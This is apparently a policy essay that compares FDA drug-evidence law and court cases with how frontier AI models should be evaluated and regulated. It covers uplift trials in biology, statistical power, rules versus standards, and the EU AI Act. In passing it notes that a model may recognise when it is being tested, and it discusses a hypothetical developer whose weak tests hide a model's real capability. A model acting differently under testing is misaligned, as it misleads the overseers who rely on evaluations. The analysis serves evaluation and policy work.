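Under a 1938 act, manufacturers only had to show that a drug was safe, and an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected. In 1962, Congress also required proof of effectiveness and made the FDA's explicit approval necessary. Congress distrusted doctors' impressions because a doctor who sees a patient improve after taking a drug cannot tell whether the patient would have recovered anyway.

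The new requirement also applied to most drugs already on the market, so the FDA had expert panels from the National Academy of Sciences review about 4,000 of them. According to the Supreme Court in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the panels found that 70 percent of about 16,500 claims lacked substantial evidence, and that only 434 drugs were effective for every use their makers claimed.

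In 1970, the FDA issued a regulation listing what an adequate study needs. The current version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, says a study's purpose is to "distinguish the effect of a drug from other influences", such as the placebo effect or biased observation. A study needs a written protocol, a control group or other comparison, suitable participants, fair assignment to groups, steps to reduce bias, reliable measures and a proper analysis. The regulation describes these features as essentials that scientists had developed over years and already recognised.

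Hynson made Lutrexin, a drug for premature labour and other conditions. The company first submitted a list of publications, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter to show that the drug worked, and later sent more data. The FDA decided that none of this met the regulation and withdrew the drug's approval without a hearing.

The Supreme Court held that the FDA could refuse a company a hearing if its studies clearly fell short of a requirement, but only if that requirement was precise. A missing statistical analysis is easy to see, but deciding whether the participants were "suitable" takes judgement, so a company faulted for its choice of participants may deserve a hearing. Hynson, the company in that case, got a hearing because most of the justices thought it had submitted enough to justify one. A federal appeals court later refused to label whole regulations precise or imprecise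 because precision "will vary with the context", according to OpenJurist's *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration*.

The same distinction would arise with AI. An official could tell at a glance whether a report on a cyber evaluation states the number of tokens per attempt. But the developer should get to present its experts on whether the 100 tasks in the invented case were suitable stand-ins for a real attack.

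Expert testimony cannot make up for inadequate studies, though. In *Warner-Lambert v. Heckler* (1986, reproduced by Justia), the manufacturers' experts testified that the submitted studies showed the drugs were effective. An administrative judge reviewed the studies individually, found that each failed the regulation's requirements, and concluded that the manufacturers had not proved their case.

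### From two trials to one

The FDA long expected at least two adequate trials. By convention, a trial has at most a 1 in 40 chance of making a useless drug look effective, so two independent trials have at most a 1 in 1,600 chance of both doing so. Since 1997, the statute has also allowed the FDA to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence".

In February 2026, the FDA announced that one trial would become its standard. The change was meant to end manufacturers' confusion about when a single trial is enough, according to Eyes On Eyecare's *New FDA policy shifts to single pivotal trial standard for NDAs* (2026). The FDA gave the details in June in a non-binding draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) interprets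 the draft as making one trial plus confirmatory evidence the default. Either the trial must be highly persuasive or the confirmatory evidence must be strong, for example because related drugs have already passed good trials.

The draft also warns that two identical trials can share the same flaw, so two different trials may be more convincing. Likewise, an AI developer would learn little from repeating a test with the same simple prompts.

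Evidence about related products is less reassuring for AI than for drugs. A new model is usually more capable than its predecessor, so a trial that found little danger in the old model is weak evidence that the new one is safe, though if the old model was dangerous, the new one probably is too.

### Randomised trials of AI assistance

Some AI evaluations already resemble drug trials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work similar to building a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly gave 77 of its 153 participants, all with little laboratory experience, access to the internet and leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025 and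 had to find their own methods. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

Only 4 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Combining the data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

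Work at a computer gave a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study was smaller and less strictly controlled. It randomly assigned only the 47 participants with a science or engineering background, while the other 10 alternated between working with and without AI. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests the novices were not getting the most out of them.

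In drug law, a "surrogate endpoint" is a measure, such as a blood test, that stands in for an outcome that matters to patients, such as survival. The FDA accepts one only with scientific evidence that it predicts that outcome. Answers to biology questions are likewise a surrogate for the ability to do laboratory work, and the two studies give reason to doubt that these answers predict a novice's success at it.

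Neither study settles how dangerous today's models are. Both used 2025 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, calls the evidence on laboratory work mixed but cites research showing that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

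Another criticism is that these studies tested the wrong people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more and will come first. Just as a drug trial should enrol the kind of patients who will take the drug, a trial of whether a model helps people cause harm should enrol people who resemble the most likely attackers. A null result for beginners therefore cannot rule out that the model would help a trained biologist cause harm.

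### Matching the drug regulation to AI evaluations

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts methods from medicine and other fields into 33 guidelines for such trials. They cover problems that drug researchers rarely face, such as a developer updating the product halfway through the trial or people in the control group secretly using it. The table compares the features in the drug regulation with current practice in AI. The last row comes from a further requirement that the test drug have a standard identity and strength.

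| Drug regulation | Counterpart for AI | What evaluators already do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written protocol | A test plan and danger threshold fixed in advance | Hong and colleagues registered their trial beforehand | The AI laws do not make developers register each test |
| Control | The same tasks with only the internet, or with an older model | Both studies compared AI users with internet users | No placebo for AI exists, and blocking AI on the internet is getting harder |
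| Suitable participants | People or tasks that resemble the threat | Both studies recruited novices | Real attackers will not enrol, and experts are hard to recruit |
| Fair assignment | Random assignment to groups | Hong and colleagues did this for all 153 people | No counterpart when a model works alone |
| Steps to reduce bias | Scorers who do not know which group did the work | Hong and colleagues did this | Participants know whether they have AI, and a model may recognise a test |
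| Reliable measures | Objective results, such as a cell count or a working exploit | Laboratory and cyber tests often have these | Little evidence links the results to real attacks |
| Proper analysis | Enough people or runs, with confidence intervals | The better trials report these | Many benchmarks report no uncertainty |
| Standardised product | One fixed version of the model | *Principles and Guidelines* recommends this | Developers keep changing models and adding tools |

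Most of the regulation applies fairly well to AI evaluations, including tests without human participants. Its biggest gap is that it doesn't specify how much effort an AI developer must put into testing a model. Testing with simple prompts is like checking a drug for side effects at a tenth of the dose patients will take.

Drug law also shows how to proceed when the ideal test would be unethical. Researchers may not poison volunteers to test a nerve agent antidote, so the FDA can accept suitable animal studies instead. Evaluators who give a model a practice server or a harmless virus make a similar compromise. The FDA makes this exception openly, for a defined class of products, which would be a good example for AI regulators.

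### Why a weak study helps an AI developer

A drug manufacturer has to prove a benefit, so it fails if its study is too small to detect one. An AI developer usually wants to show that a danger is absent, so a study too small to detect the danger gives the developer the result it wanted.

A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but far fewer people finished the core tasks. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues report this prominently, but a developer with a release date to meet might write only that it found "no significant difference".

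The same problem affects tests in which a model works alone. Suppose a model fails a task in all 30 independent runs. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 9.5 percent, so the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the model succeeds less than about one time in ten. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit.

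| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 percent | 86 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent | 18 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 2 percent |

More runs help only if they are independent. If a faulty tool makes the model fail every time, 3,000 runs provide no more information than one run.

Copying drug law's statistics without considering who benefits could make matters worse. The FDA's 1 in 40 limit protects patients from useless drugs. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a stricter significance level of 0.005, or 1 in 200, for new claims about cause and effect. That level is sensible for a claim that AI improves teaching. In a test for danger, it reduces false alarms but makes the study more likely to miss a real threat, unless the study is also larger.

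A better approach is to make the developer rule out a danger of a specified size. If the law required 95 percent confidence that a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, the developer would need 299 failures with no successes, not 30. A small study would then make it harder for the developer to meet the standard, as it does for a drug manufacturer.

Drug law already does something similar for safety. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the FDA can refuse approval if the manufacturer has not run "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug is safe, or if the FDA has too little information to decide. In 2008 guidance, since withdrawn, the FDA went further for new diabetes drugs and asked manufacturers to show before approval that the upper confidence limit for relative heart risk was below 1.8. Hong and colleagues' main result would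 fail such a test, because they estimated that AI users were 0.79 times as likely to succeed, but with an upper limit of 2.62.

Lawmakers who use drug law as a model should therefore copy its safety provisions as well as its requirement for "adequate and well-controlled investigations" of effectiveness. They would still have to decide how large a danger to rule out, and there is no agreed figure for how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

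A confidence limit would not have revealed the fault in the invented case, because the fault was in the developer's prompts. The FDA describes a related problem with trials meant to show that a new drug is about as good as an old one. If the two perform equally, both may have worked in that trial, or neither may have.

One remedy is to check that the test can detect the ability. The developer could run an older model known to solve 40 of the tasks when given good tools. If that model also scored about 12 with simple prompts, the new model's score of 12 would be no evidence of safety.

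### Approval before release

Some people want AI to go through an approval process like the FDA's. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested an FDA-like safety review to the US Senate in May 2023. Neither the AI Act nor the three state laws require such approval for frontier models.

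The most practical objection is that trials are slow. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a post by one of Hong's collaborators, reports that the trial took a team of four more than a year, during which companies launched four new frontier models. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. A trial for every model would delay releases by months, even for models that turn out to be harmless.

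The post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. Finding people who can run such trials is harder than paying for them. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is less than 0.4 percent of yearly revenue for any company above SB 53's $500 million threshold.

This compromise depends on being able to reverse a release. If a trial reveals a danger in a model that customers use through a website, the company can tighten its safeguards, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. That is a good reason to require the full trial before release for downloadable models, at least those near a danger threshold.

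A second objection is that a drug stays the same after approval, while developers keep changing their models. Drug law partly answers this by sometimes letting a manufacturer sell an approved drug in a new form without repeating the trials, if it shows that the body absorbs and processes the new form in a similar way. An AI developer could likewise rely on an earlier trial after a minor update if quick tests showed no gain in ability. Connecting the model to new laboratory or hacking tools is more like raising the dose, and should require new evidence.

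The lack of an expert agency is an obstacle, but the FDA's history shows that an agency can start before it has all the expertise it needs. The FDA borrowed experts from the National Academy of Sciences to review thousands of drugs, and a regulator of frontier AI would oversee only a few developers. The harder problem is the lack of accepted standards for AI evaluation. The FDA could base its 1970 regulation on principles that scientists already accepted, whereas *Principles and Guidelines* finds "virtually no established standards of best practice" in AI evaluation. A new agency could first require the less disputed features, such as a plan written in advance, blind scoring and enough runs, and add requirements on tasks and tools as evidence accumulates.

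Lawmakers who think full approval goes too far could copy the 1938 act instead. A developer would submit its evaluations and could release the model after a fixed period unless the agency objected. That would avoid indefinite delays, but an understaffed agency would let through models it hadn't had time to review. Since 1962, drug manufacturers have had to wait for the FDA's decision, which the statute required within 180 days.

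## Fixed rules or open-ended standards for a science that changes fast

The FDA took eight years to turn "adequate and well-controlled investigations" into a list of requirements. Lawmakers who want adequate AI evaluations also have to decide when to fill in the details. A list written now may become outdated as the science changes, but open wording may leave developers unsure what to do and make it hard for regulators to prove a breach.

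### How often people will use the law

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the best-known economic analysis of this choice, the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow compares what rules and open-ended standards cost to write and to use. A rule usually costs more to write, because someone has to do the research in advance. A standard usually costs more to use, because each company has to work out what it requires, and a court or regulator may have to do so again. The advance research is therefore worth paying for if a thousand cases depend on it, but not if only two do.

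Suppose a rule costs 10 units to write and 0.1 each time someone applies it, while an open-ended standard costs 1 to write and 1 each time. For *n* cases, the rule costs 10 + 0.1*n* and the standard costs 1 + *n*, so they cost the same at 10 cases. With 5 cases the standard is cheaper (6 against 10.5), and with 100 the rule is cheaper (20 against 101).

That calculation assumes the rule lasts. If the science moves so fast that regulators must rewrite the rule every year at full cost, the totals over five years look very different:

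| Cases per year | Rule written once | Rule rewritten every year | Open-ended standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 51 | 11 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 52.5 | 26 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 57.5 | 76 |
| 33 | 26.5 | 66.5 | 166 |

A fixed rule that lasts breaks even with an open-ended standard at two cases a year, but a rule that has to be rewritten every year breaks even at about 11. The Code's drafters expected 5 to 15 providers, so if each evaluates one model a year, either a rule or a standard could be cheaper.

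But Kaplow counts the company's cost of interpreting the law as well as the regulator's, so every model evaluation counts as a case, even if nobody disputes it. Soder and Prović (2025) estimate in *From Code to Compliance* that about 33 models exceeded the AI Act's computing threshold in July 2025. If providers evaluated that many in a year, even a rule that needed yearly rewriting would cost less than half as much as the standard. So the small number of frontier developers is a weaker argument for open-ended wording than it seems.

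The result also depends on the cost of writing the rule, which may be high. According to Soder and Prović, the Code took eleven months and four rounds of drafting, with 13 leading scientists in charge and more than 1,000 participants. If writing a rule cost 30 units instead of 10, rewriting it every year would break even only at about 33 cases a year.

Kaplow also argues that companies are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires. This matters less for frontier developers, which can afford good lawyers, than for small firms. But under an open-ended standard, a developer can also exaggerate what a stronger test would cost. It knows that cost better than the regulator does, and it benefits from exaggerating if the regulator takes expense into account.

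Fixed rules and open-ended standards differ in degree. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives the example of a law against releasing "hazardous" substances. If everyone knows that the court will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, the law works almost like a list of banned substances. The proposed register of state-of-the-art measures could make Article 55 work in the same way.

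Kaplow also rejects the common assumption that open-ended standards lead to more careful judgements. A court can in theory consider every relevant fact, but in a small dispute nobody pays for many expert studies. A regulator with few staff might likewise judge evaluations more crudely under a "state of the art" standard than under a detailed rule.

### Which rules go out of date

The AI Act contains one very clear rule, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk. In July 2025, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs warned that this threshold was losing its purpose. In a statement that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they noted that it covered only a handful of models when the Act passed and cited estimates that it would cover hundreds within a few years.

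The rule is still easy to apply, since a company can calculate whether the presumption covers its model. But it no longer covers only the most advanced models. If the largest training runs grow fourfold every year, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be ten times too low after about 20 months. Lawmakers could avoid this with a relative threshold, such as one tenth of the largest known training run. But a company could not calculate that threshold without its competitors' figures, so a regulator would have to collect them and publish the threshold.

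The outdated threshold does limited damage because it creates only a presumption, which a provider can contest. The chairs wanted providers to have a quick and reliable way to contest it. They also suggested raising the threshold, adding criteria based on capabilities, and announcing that enforcement would focus on risks specific to the frontier. Soder and Prović note that the Commission can update the threshold through a delegated act, without new legislation. Yet Kodama and Chen's 2026 guide still gives 10^25 as the practical threshold. This is a stronger reason to make someone responsible for revising such numbers than to avoid numbers altogether.

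Test scores can become outdated even faster. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduced an exam of the same name, made up of expert-level questions from many disciplines. The best model at the time scored 8 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Part of the difference may come from the testing conditions, since McFadyen and colleagues gained about 12 points on this exam just by allowing models more tokens. A rule based on the exam would have to specify those conditions as well as the score.

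Suppose a legislature had decided in early 2025 that any model scoring above 40 percent needed extra safeguards. That score was five times the best result at the time and would have seemed far off. Within 22 months, a model available to ordinary customers had scored almost twice that. The rule would then have required safeguards for models because they were good at academic questions, whether or not they were dangerous.

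A law that only required developers to run a particular test would have the opposite problem. Once strong models solved nearly every task, a developer could still run the test, report an uninformative result and claim to have complied. This problem is more worrying because companies complain about rules that are too strict but have little reason to object to a useless test that is easy to run.

Rules about procedure last much longer. Fixing the test plan in advance, reporting every run and giving confidence intervals remain good practice however capable models become. Most of the features on the FDA's 1970 list are still useful. A formula can also last longer than a number. For example, an instruction to raise the token limit until the score levels off would outlast any fixed limit.

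So rules that set named tests, passing scores or fixed budgets go out of date, but procedural rules mostly do not. In the table of costs, a procedural rule belongs in the "written once" column, where its cost is low even for a few developers. A named test belongs in the next column, where the rule is rewritten yearly, and even that may be too slow. If drafting took eleven months, as it did for the Code, a test that was difficult when the drafters chose it might be nearly useless by the time they published the rule.

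### Whether regulators can enforce a duty to test adequately

The usual objection to open-ended standards is that punishing a company under one is unfair, because the company could not have known what to do. Under the American constitutional principle of fair notice, the government may not punish people under a law so vague that a person of ordinary intelligence cannot tell what it prohibits. The similar EU principle of legal certainty requires laws to be clear enough for people to know their duties and plan accordingly.

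Neither principle requires a detailed list. EU competition law, for example, allows fines of up to 10 percent of turnover for "abuse" of a dominant market position, and "abuse" is hardly more specific than "state of the art". Two American cases about data security show more precisely where vagueness becomes a problem.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies over "unfair" business practices. It sued the hotel company Wyndham after hackers broke into its computer systems three times and, according to the FTC, obtained the data of more than 619,000 customers. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told companies which security measures they needed. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the lawsuit continue.

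The court held that Wyndham was entitled to fair notice of what the statute meant, not to certainty about the FTC's views on particular security measures. For a civil law that regulates business, the notice was enough if Wyndham could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful. The statutory test is whether a practice is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. A company can therefore compare the costs of better security with the harm it would prevent. The court accepted that some cases would be borderline, but said companies are not entitled to a law that eliminates such cases.

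The FTC alleged a clear case of inadequate security against Wyndham. According to the complaint, the company had no firewalls at all at critical points in its network, left some customer files unencrypted, and let some users keep factory-set passwords. The FTC had advised against many of these practices in a 2007 guidebook. After the second break-in, Wyndham could hardly have been surprised that a court might find its security inadequate. The Third Circuit decided only that the FTC could try to prove that Wyndham had broken the law.

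Three years later, the FTC lost a related dispute in another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit. At LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, someone had installed a file-sharing program on the billing manager's computer, against company policy, and the program exposed a file of patients' personal information. The FTC ordered LabMD to create a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such data. In *LabMD v Fed Trade Commission* (2018), the court assumed for the sake of argument that the company's negligence was an unfair practice, but struck down the order as too vague to enforce.

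To explain why, the court imagined a later hearing at which the FTC complained that LabMD's programme lacked some measure, "x". LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme does not need x, and the FTC's equally qualified expert disagrees. The order does not mention x, so the judge has no basis for choosing between them. The FTC therefore cannot prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, as contempt requires. If the judge required x anyway, the FTC could return to demand y and then z, and the court would end up running LabMD's business.

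LabMD could have faced a penalty of up to $41,484 for each violation of the order, or for each day of a continuing violation, which made the order's vagueness harder to excuse. The court suggested that the FTC might have been able to enforce a narrower order requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs.

According to the privacy law blog TeachPrivacy, the Eleventh Circuit seems to have avoided a conflict with *Wyndham* by not deciding whether LabMD broke the law. The two decisions are fairly compatible, because a court can use an open-ended law to decide that a company's past conduct was unlawful, but an order about its future conduct has to specify what it must do. Kaplow's analysis supports this distinction because he finds precision more valuable when a decision directly controls future behaviour, as an injunction does.

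In January 2020, the FTC said it had significantly improved its orders the previous year, partly because of the LabMD decision. It hoped the new orders would be "clearer to companies" and easier to enforce, according to the law journal post *New and improved*. In *A New Decade and New Cybersecurity Orders at the FTC*, Milch and Bieler (2020) observed that the newest orders no longer included "reasonableness", but doubted that the replacement put the FTC in a much stronger position.

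An open-ended duty to test models adequately is easiest to enforce against the worst tests. Suppose a law imposed that duty, and a regulator sued the developer in the invented case, whose model scored 12 out of 100 with simple prompts. *Wyndham* would help the regulator. If published research and official guidance already recommended giving models tools, the developer could foresee that a court might find its test inadequate. Using no tools at all resembles having no firewall. The developer would have a much better argument if it had used tools and fine-tuning but chosen a fine-tuning method that only half the experts preferred.

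If the regulator won, it should not ask the court to order the developer to "test adequately" in future. At the next release, the developer might allow 10 million tokens per attempt and the regulator might demand 50 million, and the judge would face the same dispute between experts as in *LabMD*. A better order would require the developer, before each release in the next three years, to:

- fine-tune the model on cyber tasks and give it a command line;
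- raise the token limit until a tenfold increase adds less than one point to the score;
- send the results to the regulator.

A judge could check each of these steps without deciding what "adequate" means. But the order would be a fixed rule for one company, and the methods it requires could go out of date. The three-year limit would reduce that problem. The regulator could also ask the court to amend the order earlier, after giving the developer notice and a chance to respond.

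The Eleventh Circuit's decision binds only federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, so it does not control California's lawsuit against OpenAI. California would still be wise to define what it means by secure test environments and proper monitoring. In the EU, if the Commission issued a decision telling a provider only to use the state of the art, it would be repeating Article 55 without explaining what the provider should do differently.

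*Wyndham* also suggests a risk for agencies that write detailed testing regulations. The court said that a company is entitled to more certainty about what the law requires when an agency penalises it under the agency's own interpretation of a regulation. If a regulation required "suitable tools" and the agency later said that this had always included fine-tuning, a developer could have a stronger fair-notice defence than it would under a broad statute.

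### Ways to combine the two

Most practical proposals combine an open-ended duty with some more specific content that someone can update.

| Design | Example | How quickly the details can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended duty plus measures that count as sufficient | Article 55 with a future harmonised standard | When the Commission cites a new edition | An outdated measure may still protect a company |
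| Delegated updating | The Commission's power to change the 10^25 threshold | Probably within months | Nobody may use the power |
| Scheduled review | The Code's review at least every two years | Usually at the next review | The science may change before then |
| Regulator guidance | The AI Office's advice on the Code | Possibly within weeks | It does not bind courts |

A list of sufficient measures gives cautious developers certainty while leaving others free to use better methods. Lawmakers could make the list safer by giving each measure an expiry date. For example, a listed cyber test might protect developers for only 12 months unless the regulator renewed it. Developers would have less certainty if the regulator was slow, but an obsolete test would not keep protecting them. Lawmakers could also withdraw the protection from a developer that knew a stronger test had produced a worrying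 result. The developer in the invented case could not then rely on its result of 12 if its own engineers had already seen the model reach 41.

The Code's chairs recommended regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases and guidance from the AI Office in between. Two years is reasonable for procedures but too long for named tests, since the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8 to 74.2 percent in less than two years.

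The Code also requires signatories to do some of the updating. A signatory must keep its framework at least state of the art and record each update with a version number, a date and an explanation. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The AI Office could use these forecasts to see that it will soon need a harder test, before the signatory finishes the model that makes the old test useless.

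The Code uses fixed rules where the science makes no difference, such as for deadlines that anyone can check without an expert. For example, a signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market.

Guidance is probably the best way to handle details that change every few months. It makes an open-ended duty easier to follow, as the government study does in Kaplow's example, and it can help a regulator show fair notice, as the FTC's guidebook did in *Wyndham*. But out-of-date guidance can be worse than none, because a developer can cite it to defend a weak test. Keeping it current takes people who understand the tests. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the AI Act to grow to 200. They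 also wanted much higher pay for technical experts and faster recruitment.

### Starting with principles and moving to rules

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that the right mix of rules and open-ended standards, which they call "principles", changes over time. They recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. They think the law should then probably become more rule-based, though some requirements could be rules from the start.

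Schuett and colleagues' recommendation depends on seven assumptions. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are still new. They assume that developers are best placed to invent better practices, have incentives that differ from the public interest, and can cope with uncertain rules. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, and are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept that a more rule-based approach might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong.

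Most of the assumptions still look sound. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue can cope with some legal uncertainty. The last assumption is more doubtful, because a regulator needs much of the same knowledge to judge a test as to write a rule about it. AISI's measurements of how token limits affect cyber scores would help a regulator do both.

The proposal depends on its recommendation to supervise developers closely. Without supervision, a developer whose incentives differ from the public interest can interpret a principle in whatever way is most convenient. The EU comes fairly close to the proposal, since Article 55 sets a broad duty and the AI Office can investigate. California's SB 53 gives developers similar freedom over their methods but requires neither adequate testing nor an audit.

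More recent writers disagree about how far and how fast to move towards rules. ARI complained in 2025 that SB 53 lacks a "level of sufficiency", which is a reason to set some minimum now. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) think technical standards can already govern how evaluators run and report tests, even though models' answers vary. Coglianese and Crum (2025) think AI is too varied and changes too fast for uniform design rules or performance tests. If they are right, detailed rules may never replace companies' own plans, however much regulators learn.

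The disagreement over rules and standards is smaller for individual requirements than for AI as a whole. Coglianese and Crum's argument gives little reason to oppose a law that makes every developer report its token limits, tools and failed runs. Such a law would have made the developer in the invented case disclose that its result of 12 came from simple prompts, though it would not settle how much risk is acceptable.

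Regulators could sensibly turn a principle into a rule for a method such as fine-tuning once several independent laboratories have applied the same written procedure to the same model and obtained similar results. Regulators could arrange these trials themselves instead of waiting for the field to agree. They would still need to check that the procedure brings out abilities that simpler tests miss, because laboratories can agree on a score that is too low.
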